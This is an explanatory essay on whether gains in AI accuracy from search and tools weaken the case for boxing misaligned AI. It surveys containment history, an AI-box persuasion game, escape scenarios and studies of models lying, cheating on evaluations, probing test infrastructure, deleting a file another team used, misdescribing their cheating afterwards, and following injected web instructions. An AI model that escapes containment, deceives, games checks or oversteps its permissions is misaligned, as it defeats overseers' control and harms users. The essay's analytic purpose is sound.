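# Do gains in AI reliability weaken the case for containing misaligned AI?

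## What boxing is, and the argument from better accuracy

AI boxing, or isolation, means restricting an AI system's channels to the outside world so that it cannot cause harm even if it tries. These channels include network connections, control of machinery, and conversation, since people act on what they read. Many writers prefer "containment" or "confinement" to "boxing"; Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat all three terms as synonyms. In practice, boxing usually means using a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the AI system's actions run.

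The proposal to box AI dates from the 1980s, when machines of general intelligence were purely hypothetical. Since the early 2020s, developers have mostly done the opposite, giving their models search engines, document collections and the means to run code, and the models' answers have become more accurate as a result. One could argue that if this access has made AI systems more reliable, the case for containing them must be weaker than it once looked. The strength of that argument depends largely on what boxing was supposed to prevent.

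### Where the idea came from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits the idea to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected superhuman machines to threaten the human position in the world, and proposed confining them physically or by rules so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge thought physical confinement was hopeless. In his thought experiment, a person is locked in a house with a thin data link to his masters, and his only advantage is that he thinks a million times faster than they do. If a master pauses for one minute, the prisoner has almost two years to plan his next message. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

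In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, turned the same worry into a game called the AI-box experiment. One person plays a boxed AI and another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk over a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand never to let the AI out. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum, set at $10 for the first run in March 2002 and $20 for the second that July. After those two runs Yudkowsky wrote a protocol, under which the AI player may not offer real money or win by a verbal trick, and the gatekeeper may resist by any means except leaving the conversation. Neither player may reveal what the other said.

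Yudkowsky played the AI both times. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that he persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, and that other players later repeated the result. This is thin evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls it anecdotal, and nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers because the transcripts are secret. On the other hand, the player in the box was only human. The dialogue Yudkowsky uses to introduce the game also includes a concession, which people tend to forget, that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than a human.

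In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the strictest version of the proposal, which he called the "leakproof singularity". (The singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems.) He suggested creating such systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, and watching how they behaved. He argued that this ideal is unattainable, because researchers learn nothing from a simulation they cannot observe, and anything they observe has already leaked out. A superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could use what its observers saw to get them to let it out. The designers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, which means no conversation and no human texts. Chalmers concluded that no box would hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but that an imperfect box was still worth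 having for earlier and weaker systems. If those turned out to be benign, their makers could remove the barriers in stages.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined the problem and proposed a confinement protocol. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefit. One measure in this line of work limits the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions. Babcock and his co-authors grant that this would stop the system from persuading people to release it, but add that it would severely limit the system's usefulness.

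Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied a looser arrangement, the Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They found that even this presents considerable challenges, because people will act on its answers. A chatbot with no tools looks much like a weak oracle, which is one reason the old literature can seem to apply directly to present-day products.

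### The danger that boxing was meant for

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who designed the oracle, worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, not that it would get its facts wrong. The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues rest on a similar premise, the theory of "basic AI drives". According to this theory, an advanced AI will come to seek self-preservation, self-improvement and resources, because these help with almost any goal. A system with such drives would have reason to falsify its tests, hide copies of itself in the firmware of devices and break into other computers. Babcock and colleagues want barriers against these actions.

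They also say that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as able as a person at most cognitive tasks) would not need a container if it had learned human values and helped its makers find and fix its faults. They see containment as a way to test systems that may lack those properties, and reject it as a long-term solution. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the field, likewise bases containment on the idea that an AGI could act against human interests. It describes the box as a control on what passes between the AGI and people.

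A system doesn't need to be malicious to do this. The 2016 paper works through an example in which a capable system has learned to play *Super Mario Brothers* and its only goal is a high score. Human players already know of bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field can hold. The system finds these bugs too. If the software that reports the score to the system uses a wider number format than the game does, a higher score may be possible, so the system has a reason to look for another flaw, in the program that runs the game. Exploiting that flaw lets it run code on an ordinary server, from which it may discover the internet. The system has made no mistake about the game, and a developer who looked only at its scores would have seen steady improvement.

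The container that Babcock and colleagues specify suits this kind of opponent, and its precautions would make little sense against a program that is merely unreliable. It must close every channel that the developers did not intend, starting with internet access and including radio interference from the hardware, deleted files on the disk, and any data that survive from one test to the next. It must also protect the logs and the automatic shutdown triggers from the system under test. They think unplugging the network cable is not enough, because a disconnected machine can still tamper with the evidence about itself.

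The 2016 paper's abstract mentions security risks from "accidents and defects". In context, the accident is that developers build a system with motives or abilities they did not foresee, and the system then competently pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. This is different from ordinary error, although the phrase sounds closer to it.

### Retrieval and tool access

A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. These hold a compressed and imperfect record of the training text, which stops at some date. Retrieval means fetching documents from a stored collection or the web for the model to use in its answer. Software turns the user's question into a query, a search engine ranks documents against that query, and the software pastes the best passages into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer using those passages,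 without any change to its parameters.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which phone is a manufacturer's current top model. If the chatbot's training text ended last year, it may confidently name last year's phone. With a web search, it can find the manufacturer's own page and answer correctly. If The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) is correct, users quite often get the outdated answer. The blog says Google's software decides for each question whether to give its Gemini model the search tool, and that without the tool, Gemini answers from stale training data and doesn't indicate that it hasn't searched. The blog is anonymous and relies on a help forum, a leaked set of instructions and users' own tests, so it is useful as an illustration of the error but weaker as evidence of how often it happens.

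Tool access, the wider category, means letting a model call outside functions such as search, code execution or a browser. A language model produces only text, so its developers train it to write requests in a fixed format, such as the name of a calculator function and two numbers to multiply. A program around the model detects these requests, carries them out and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then continues. This cycle can repeat many times within one task. The same cycle that replaces a guess at a product with a calculator's exact figure can also let the model's text change things in the world, if the tool is an email account or a command line.

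Retrieval opens the inward channel that Chalmers wanted to keep shut, and many tools open outward ones. A live web search opens both, since the query travels to someone else's computer. In 2002, Yudkowsky had already noted in his protocol that a real AI could obviously use "input-only access" to the internet, a connection that can only request pages, to escape.

Developers connected their models to the web anyway. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that sceptics used to dismiss the danger because they thought nobody would be so foolish. It says AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, within limits that people regularly break. According to the supplement, they do this because an AI that can read a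 customer's email and browse the web earns more money. The supplement comes from committed opponents of the whole enterprise, but its account is hard to fault on this point. The change of practice is therefore poor evidence about the merits of boxing, since companies could have connected their models for the revenue whether or not the old worry was sound.

### The argument

The argument from better accuracy tries to supply the missing reason. Set out in steps, it runs:

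1. People proposed isolation in order to make AI safer.
2. Retrieval and tool access have reduced the errors that AI systems make.
3. Those gains required developers to give up isolation.
4. Fewer errors make a system safer in the sense that isolation was about.

So the case for isolation is weaker than it was.

This argument is a reconstruction; nobody seems to have published it in full. Some published views come close. *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) criticizes containment research for presupposing a binary world in which an AGI is in a zero-sum contest with everyone else. A reader who agrees will want to give more weight to ordinary failures, but the criticism alone has no bearing on whether search tools help. Researchers who expect the failures of advanced AI to look mostly like accidents come closer to the argument. If they are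 right, reducing errors reduces the main danger.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is an empirical question. The third depends on what "required" means. A developer can copy an encyclopaedia into a sandbox and let the model search it without a live connection. WebGPT, a question-answering model that OpenAI built in 2021, could go online only to send search queries and follow existing links. Isolation comes in degrees, so a gain in accuracy may require giving up some of it but not all.

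The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, the other three establish only that developers reduced one danger by giving up a protection against another. A bank that opens all its customer records to every clerk may well find that the clerks make fewer mistakes. But it had restricted the records to guard against the occasional thief, and the number of mistakes doesn't obviously indicate the number of thieves. Defending the premise requires showing either that errors and misaligned conduct have common causes, so that fewer errors suggest less misaligned conduct, or that misaligned conduct is so improbable that errors make up nearly all of the risk.

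Even without the fourth premise, gains in accuracy from open access count to some extent against isolation. Let *p* be the chance that a system is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. Let *r* be the amount by which isolation would lower the chance of serious harm if the system were misaligned, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the usefulness lost through isolation, including through errors that a search would have prevented. Isolation is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. These gains in accuracy raise *C*. The four-premise argument also requires *p* × *r* × *L* to fall, and only the fourth premise gives any reason to think it does.

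## Honest errors, misalignment and cases in between

The argument that better accuracy weakens the case for boxing works only if the errors that search tools reduce are linked to the conduct that boxing is meant to stop. An honest error is a wrong output or harmful act by a system that did not represent it as wrong or unwanted. Such a system fails to do what its developers or users intend, whereas a misaligned one tends to act against their intentions. Honest errors are events and misalignment is a lasting tendency, so a misaligned model will still sometimes get a date wrong, and getting every date right would not show that a model is aligned.

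### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes this distinction in detail. It divides the ways advanced AI could do severe harm into four areas. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately directs the system to do harm. Structural risk arises when many people, organizations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. The other two areas, misalignment and mistakes, differ in what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A system makes a mistake when a short sequence of its outputs directly causes harm and it did not know the outputs would have consequences the developer didn't want.

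"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" illustrates a mistake with an AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that hold up when people check them. The operators of the grid could prevent another such power cut by giving the agent the maintenance records. More information might only help the other system write more convincing false answers, even though its behaviour looks much less harmful from the outside.

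Shah and colleagues recommend different remedies for mistakes and misalignment. Their remedies for mistakes are more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and deployment in stages. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones. They also think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. For misalignment, they recommend that developers train the model to have the right goals but assume the training may have failed. Developers would therefore treat the model like an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access. They also suggest strengthening sandboxes before models become able to copy their own parameters out of the laboratory.

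Under this scheme, a search tool that makes answers more accurate addresses mistakes, while isolation addresses misalignment. The AI company Anthropic makes a similar distinction by excluding "honest mistakes" from one of its risk reports. But Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

### Random faults and opponents

Security engineers made a similar distinction decades earlier. In 1995 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described their work as "programming Satan's computer". Bruce Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) contrasts this with programming "Murphy's computer", named after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. A reliable program has to keep working despite random errors, whereas a secure one has to keep working while an intelligent opponent tries to make it fail in the worst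 way at the worst moment.

Honest errors and misalignment call for different tests. Suppose an input *x* occurs with probability *P(x)* and causes a loss *L(x)*. Engineers can use sampling for average-case testing, which estimates the sum of *P(x)* × *L(x)* over all inputs. If a program passes *n* random trials without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so three million clean trials support a rate below one in a million. This holds only if real use resembles the trials. An opponent who finds the one bad input in a million will supply it every time, so the program's good average won't protect against the attack. Worst-case analysis therefore looks for the largest *L(x)* that anyone could cause, however small *P(x)* is in ordinary use.

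The same difference affects backup systems. If two independent checks each miss one random fault in a thousand, both will miss about one in a million. An opponent looks for a case that both checks miss, so multiplying the two rates no longer gives the risk.

Schneier tells engineers to imagine the opponent inside their own system. A misaligned AI would itself be the opponent, and it could take the checks into account when choosing its outputs. Honest errors behave more like random faults, although they are rarely strictly random. A model can get the same fact wrong every time, which is why some researchers measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. Boxing is a worst-case measure, since a computer with no network connection can't send stolen data over a network, however often the program on it would try.

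### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

If misaligned conduct always rose and fell with errors, developers could measure only the errors. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this for lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define accuracy as agreement between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as agreement between its statements and its beliefs. They point out that many tests developers present as tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model that has only learned more facts appears more honest.

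MASK consists of 1,500 examples, of which the team published 1,000 and held back 500 to detect models that had become too well fitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then runs in three steps:

1. A prompt written by a person puts the model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a text meant for the public. The model's reply contains its statement, *S*.
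2. In separate conversations, the testers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, *B*. If not, the testers record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and extracts the value that each one gives. Software compares these values with each other and with the true value, *T*. If *S* differs from *B*, the model lied. If *B* differs from *T*, it was inaccurate.

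A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 15%, and sticks to that figure under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If it believes the correct figure but claims 8%, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do replies on questions where the model has no settled belief.

Ren and colleagues ran 30 models through the test. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Of the leading models for which they give a full breakdown, none was plainly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. The Spearman rank correlation with training computation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, on a scale where 100% means two rankings match exactly, zero means they are unrelated and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

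The negative figure probably overstates the case. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models give consistent answers more often. Under the scoring rules, a model without a consistent belief can't lie, so small models get some of their honesty score from being inconsistent. It is safer to conclude that more computation reliably improved accuracy but did not reliably improve honesty. The scoring is also somewhat noisy. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the lie rates themselves are out of date.

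A more serious limit of MASK is that the pressure to lie often comes from the prompt. A model that writes a misleading press statement because its user wants one is deceiving the public, but it isn't working against the user. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, which suggests that they sometimes lied because the prompt called for it. MASK is good evidence that a test of accuracy can't replace a test of honesty, but much weaker evidence about how often models act against their makers.

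### A model that guesses often and cheats rarely

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, gives a more recent example of the two coming apart. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by a firm that tests AI models, gives its "hallucination rate" at maximum effort as 59%. This does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The rate is

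*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined to answer. Correct answers don't enter into it. If a model with this rate got 500 questions out of 1,000 right, it would give wrong answers to 295 of the other 500, and a partial answer or none to the remaining 205.

The questions come from the AA-Omniscience test. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models must answer them without tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who designed the original test, told models to answer only when confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Astra answered the second-largest share of questions correctly, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it usually guessed when it lacked the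 answer.

In September, Artificial Analysis had reported a rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor. The rise from 51% to 59% may not reflect a real decline in performance, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October, removing public ones and those that had become too easy.

The security startup Gray Swan includes a test of reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. AI agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan counts the runs in which they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the ranking, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

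Artificial Analysis asked factual questions and allowed no tools, while Gray Swan watched agents at work, and the two firms tested different sets of models. Their two figures are therefore not enough to calculate how closely guessing and cheating are correlated across models. But one model is enough to show that frequent guessing and rare cheating can coexist.

A cheating rate of 0.8% does not rule out other forms of misalignment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the model "pretty misaligned" and finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is an impression, not a count, but it could be true alongside Gray Swan's result, since a model can produce what a grader likes without tampering with anything. The 0.8% is also an average over chosen scenarios. If the same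 rate held in real use, a million tasks would include 8,000 instances of cheating, and the average does not show how bad the worst of them would be.

### Cases in between

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that "knowingly" is hard to apply to software, so they give a more exact definition. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. It counts even if the model cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. If a model jokes about death with someone it doesn't know is at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

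Confident inventions, such as many of Astra's wrong guesses, are hard to classify under this definition. An invented answer is an honest error if nothing inside the model marks it as doubtful, but it counts as misaligned if a probe could detect the doubt, because the reason is then intrinsic. Jackson and colleagues say training is a likely cause, because most benchmarks reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence. MASK would often record "no belief" for these answers, since a model that invents an answer may invent a different one next time. Such a model misrepresents how sure it is, but it probably has no settled view of the fact to misrepresent. Under either classification, isolating the model would not fix the problem, but giving it a search engine often would.

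Shortcuts that a model takes despite a warning are closer to misalignment. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%, for example by searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions included a list of forbidden acts and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Under these instructions the rate fell to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

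Some of the cheating that stopped under the strictest instructions may have been deliberate. Those instructions added a penalty as well as information about the rules, so some models may have stopped to avoid the penalty. The remaining 8.5% was not necessarily all deliberate, since a model can have a warning in its input and still fail to apply it to the step it is about to take.

Reckless actions are also hard to classify. Faisal describes a run in Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent acted knowingly if it had seen that the file was in use, and made a mistake if it had no way of telling. But it may instead have recognized that someone might need the file and deleted it anyway. Shah and colleagues' definitions depend on whether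 the system knew of the harm, so it is unclear how they would classify a system that knew only of a risk.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, regardless of what the model knew. Its programming tasks contain planted loopholes so that software can record when an agent uses one, because human and AI judges can both be unreliable. An agent caught this way may not have thought it was cheating.

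In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated network, within stated limits. Every model AISI checked went outside the limits in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said the step had been allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. In other runs, however, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. A single cheating rate can therefore include both honest errors and knowing violations.

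An agent can also do harm because a third party has misled it. For example, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, such as an order to forward the user's files, and the agent obeys it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Gray Swan tests for it separately from reward hacking. If the agent took the text for a genuine request, it did not know that its act was unwanted, so it made a mistake by Shah and colleagues' definition. But an intelligent attacker can try different wordings until one works, so average-case testing is of little use even though the agent is honest.

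This case shows that honest mistakes are not always random and that an opponent can be involved even when the AI is not misaligned. It also gives a reason for some isolation that has nothing to do with misalignment. An agent that cannot read the open web will not meet text that a stranger has planted there, and one that cannot send email will not forward the files. Live search corrects honest errors about the world, but it also exposes the agent to people who want to cause new ones.

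### Whether models can "know"

To apply the "knowing" criterion, a tester has to establish that the model represented what its action would do and that it represented this as something the developers did not want. Ren and colleagues show that the first can be done for simple facts without settling whether models have beliefs in the human sense. They treat a belief as an answer that stays the same across related questions when nobody is applying pressure. As a check, they took GPT-4o out of its role after it had replied and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

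Whether a model knows what its developers want is harder to test, because rules are often vague and the model can misread them. AISI found that asking a model afterwards is unreliable, and models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. A tester could adapt the MASK method by showing the same model the rules in a fresh conversation and asking whether a given step is allowed. If the model consistently says no but takes the step when under pressure to succeed, it acted knowingly in the same sense that models lie on MASK.

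Shah and colleagues' wider definition avoids the need for any such answers, but it is very broad. One of their examples of misalignment is a program that rejects loan applications from minority groups because of a bias it has learned. Another is a stock-trading system whose training rewarded undetected fraud, so that it came to "honestly believe" its trades were legitimate. Each trade would look like an honest error in the usual sense, although the tendency behind it is misaligned. This breadth is useful to a developer who wants to find faults in training, but less useful for deciding what to isolate, since the loan program isn't trying to get past anyone.

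For that decision, it may be more practical to watch what happens when someone removes the cause of a failure or blocks the way it happened. The grid agent stops overloading the line once it has the maintenance records. In Kouremetis's study, by contrast, stricter instructions shifted the cheating from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. This may be partly because the instructions specifically forbade searching for solutions.

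AISI describes a clearer instance, in which its staff had accidentally made a hacking exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI does not claim that the model meant to deceive anyone, and it did not need to settle that question before strengthening its defences.

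## What studies of retrieval and tools measured

The argument that better accuracy weakens the case for containment depends on retrieval and tool access having reduced the errors AI systems make. The evidence on web search mostly supports this, although the gains depend heavily on the questions asked and some researchers find almost none. Nearly all of this evidence concerns unintentional errors.

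### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to search with Bing, quote passages from web pages and write answers from the quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the forum's highest-voted answers.

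The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But WebGPT sometimes relied on bad sources, as when it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. On the Reddit questions, its false statements were mostly errors in paraphrasing or combining its sources.

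It is unclear how much of the gain came from search, because WebGPT also learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations and 16,000 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model picked one. GPT-3 had none of this help. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts, because their judges found subtle inventions hard to spot.

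The WebGPT paper also warned that its training method rewarded the model for references that judges would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence. A model trained this way can earn part of its score by quoting selectively. The paper reported early signs of this problem, since WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed, and said the problem was likely to get worse with more capable models.

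### The same model with and without search

Later researchers have isolated the effect of search better by running the same model with and without it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model added two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then looked up the sources for a sample of the claims, reading them in full where necessary. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For programming, it instead counted responses that used packages or functions that do not exist.

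Fan and colleagues ran two models both ways, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode. These are the hallucination rates, in percent:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
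| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, with the largest gains in research and medicine. With search, Opus did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. Most of the remaining errors involved crediting a source with something it did not support, which Opus did in 29.5% of its claims and GPT-5.2 in 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to research papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

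These rates measure whether a source supports a claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. A model without search has to cite from memory, so some of the improvement probably comes from better citations rather than better knowledge. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

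Short questions with one clear answer are much easier. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a widely used test of such questions. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are thought to be faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

Search may also do little for the questions people usually ask. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, took questions from real conversations with chatbots and ran three leading models with and without search. An automated fact-checker split the answers to factual questions into separate claims and searched Google for evidence on each one. Search did not make the answers meaningfully more accurate. One likely reason is that leading models can already answer many everyday questions, such as which foods are high in protein, from memory. Consistent with this, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*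 (2026) found that search results helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct false statements, but that the gains were marginal for the stronger models and larger for the weaker ones.

Testing the same model with and without search does not always isolate the effect of search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) compares five commercial models on multiple-choice questions. Three of them answered in one step without search and in two steps with it, so any difference in their scores could come partly from the extra step.

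Error rates have also fallen between models that all had search. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's. At least one major error appeared in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's. Both models could browse, so having the tool does not explain the difference, although GPT-5-thinking may have used it better.

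OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports substantially fewer factual errors for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had flagged a mistake. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but these figures probably measure something other than factual errors of this kind, since OpenAI lists them under alignment and they match the threefold drop it reports in false statements about the model's own capabilities.

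The second premise therefore holds for search on difficult factual questions. On everyday questions, search has a small effect on leading models, and better models account for some of the general improvement.

### What the questions leave out

All of these accuracy tests use questions an ordinary user might ask, and none includes a model with a reason to mislead the user. TruthfulQA is adversarial only in its choice of questions. Suppose a model deliberately lied in one of every thousand claims. A sample of 1,500 claims, the most that HalluHard checked per model in any one subject, would contain an average of 1.5 lies. The judge would record them as hallucinations, and the score would barely change.

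Developers already treat misleading behaviour separately from factual errors, as the MASK paper recommended. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers factual errors and deception in different sections. In one of the deception tests, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to admit that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra.

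Even this test measures only how honest a model is about a broken tool. It does not compare models with and without working search, so it cannot show whether search makes a model more or less honest.

### Accuracy and refusals in the same study

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and access to outside documents might change how reliably they do so. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured this alongside accuracy in five models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The number before each "B" is the model's parameter count in billions, and these models are very small by current standards.

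Each model first answered without outside sources. It then answered as part of an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as part of two agents, built with the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen, that could search the open web. For comparison, Yu and colleagues included "uncensored" versions of the four models other than GPT-4o-mini. Other developers had altered these versions to refuse less.

The team measured accuracy only for Llama. A grading model, Prometheus, compared Llama's answers with reference documents and scored them from 1 to 5. On questions about Wikipedia content, the average score rose from 2.15 without retrieval to 2.95 with it. On questions about web content, it rose from 3.30 to 3.59 with the AutoGen agent and to 3.68 with the Agno agent.

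Yu and colleagues measured safety with two sets of questions about social bias, from the BBQ and AIR-Bench-2024 tests, and two sets of harmful requests. The harmful requests were 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful tasks for web agents from SafeArena. Refusal rates fell in all 60 combinations of model, agent and test. The largest fall on the harmful requests was Qwen's on XSTest, from 0.96 without retrieval to 0.55 with the Agno web agent.

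That result is the extreme case. With the AutoGen web agent, Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest was still 0.82, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.96 to 0.89 with one web agent and 0.85 with the other. The most direct evidence that accuracy can rise while refusal falls comes from Llama, because the team measured both for it. With the Wikipedia agent, its answers improved by 0.80 points while its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 0.98 to 0.86.

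When refusals fell, responses sometimes became only slightly more harmful. Prometheus also scored the content of the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. On XSTest, Qwen's average with the Agno web agent fell from 4.91 to 4.14, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 4.93 to 4.73. Much of what the agents no longer refused was probably only mildly harmful. The drop was larger on SafeArena, where Mistral's average fell from 4.16 to 3.25.

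The bias scores, where lower means more biased, fell further but are harder to interpret. Gemma's average on BBQ dropped from 4.83 to 2.22 with the Wikipedia agent. The original BBQ questions describe invented situations that a search could not find, so Yu and colleagues rewrote them as general questions, such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An answer that reports the statistics may be correct and still score badly for repeating a stereotype. Their own example of bias is an answer about domestic violence that they call "statistically supported". Some of the measured increase in bias may therefore reflect the same improvement in factual answers that counted as a gain on the accuracy tests.

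### Possible causes and remedies

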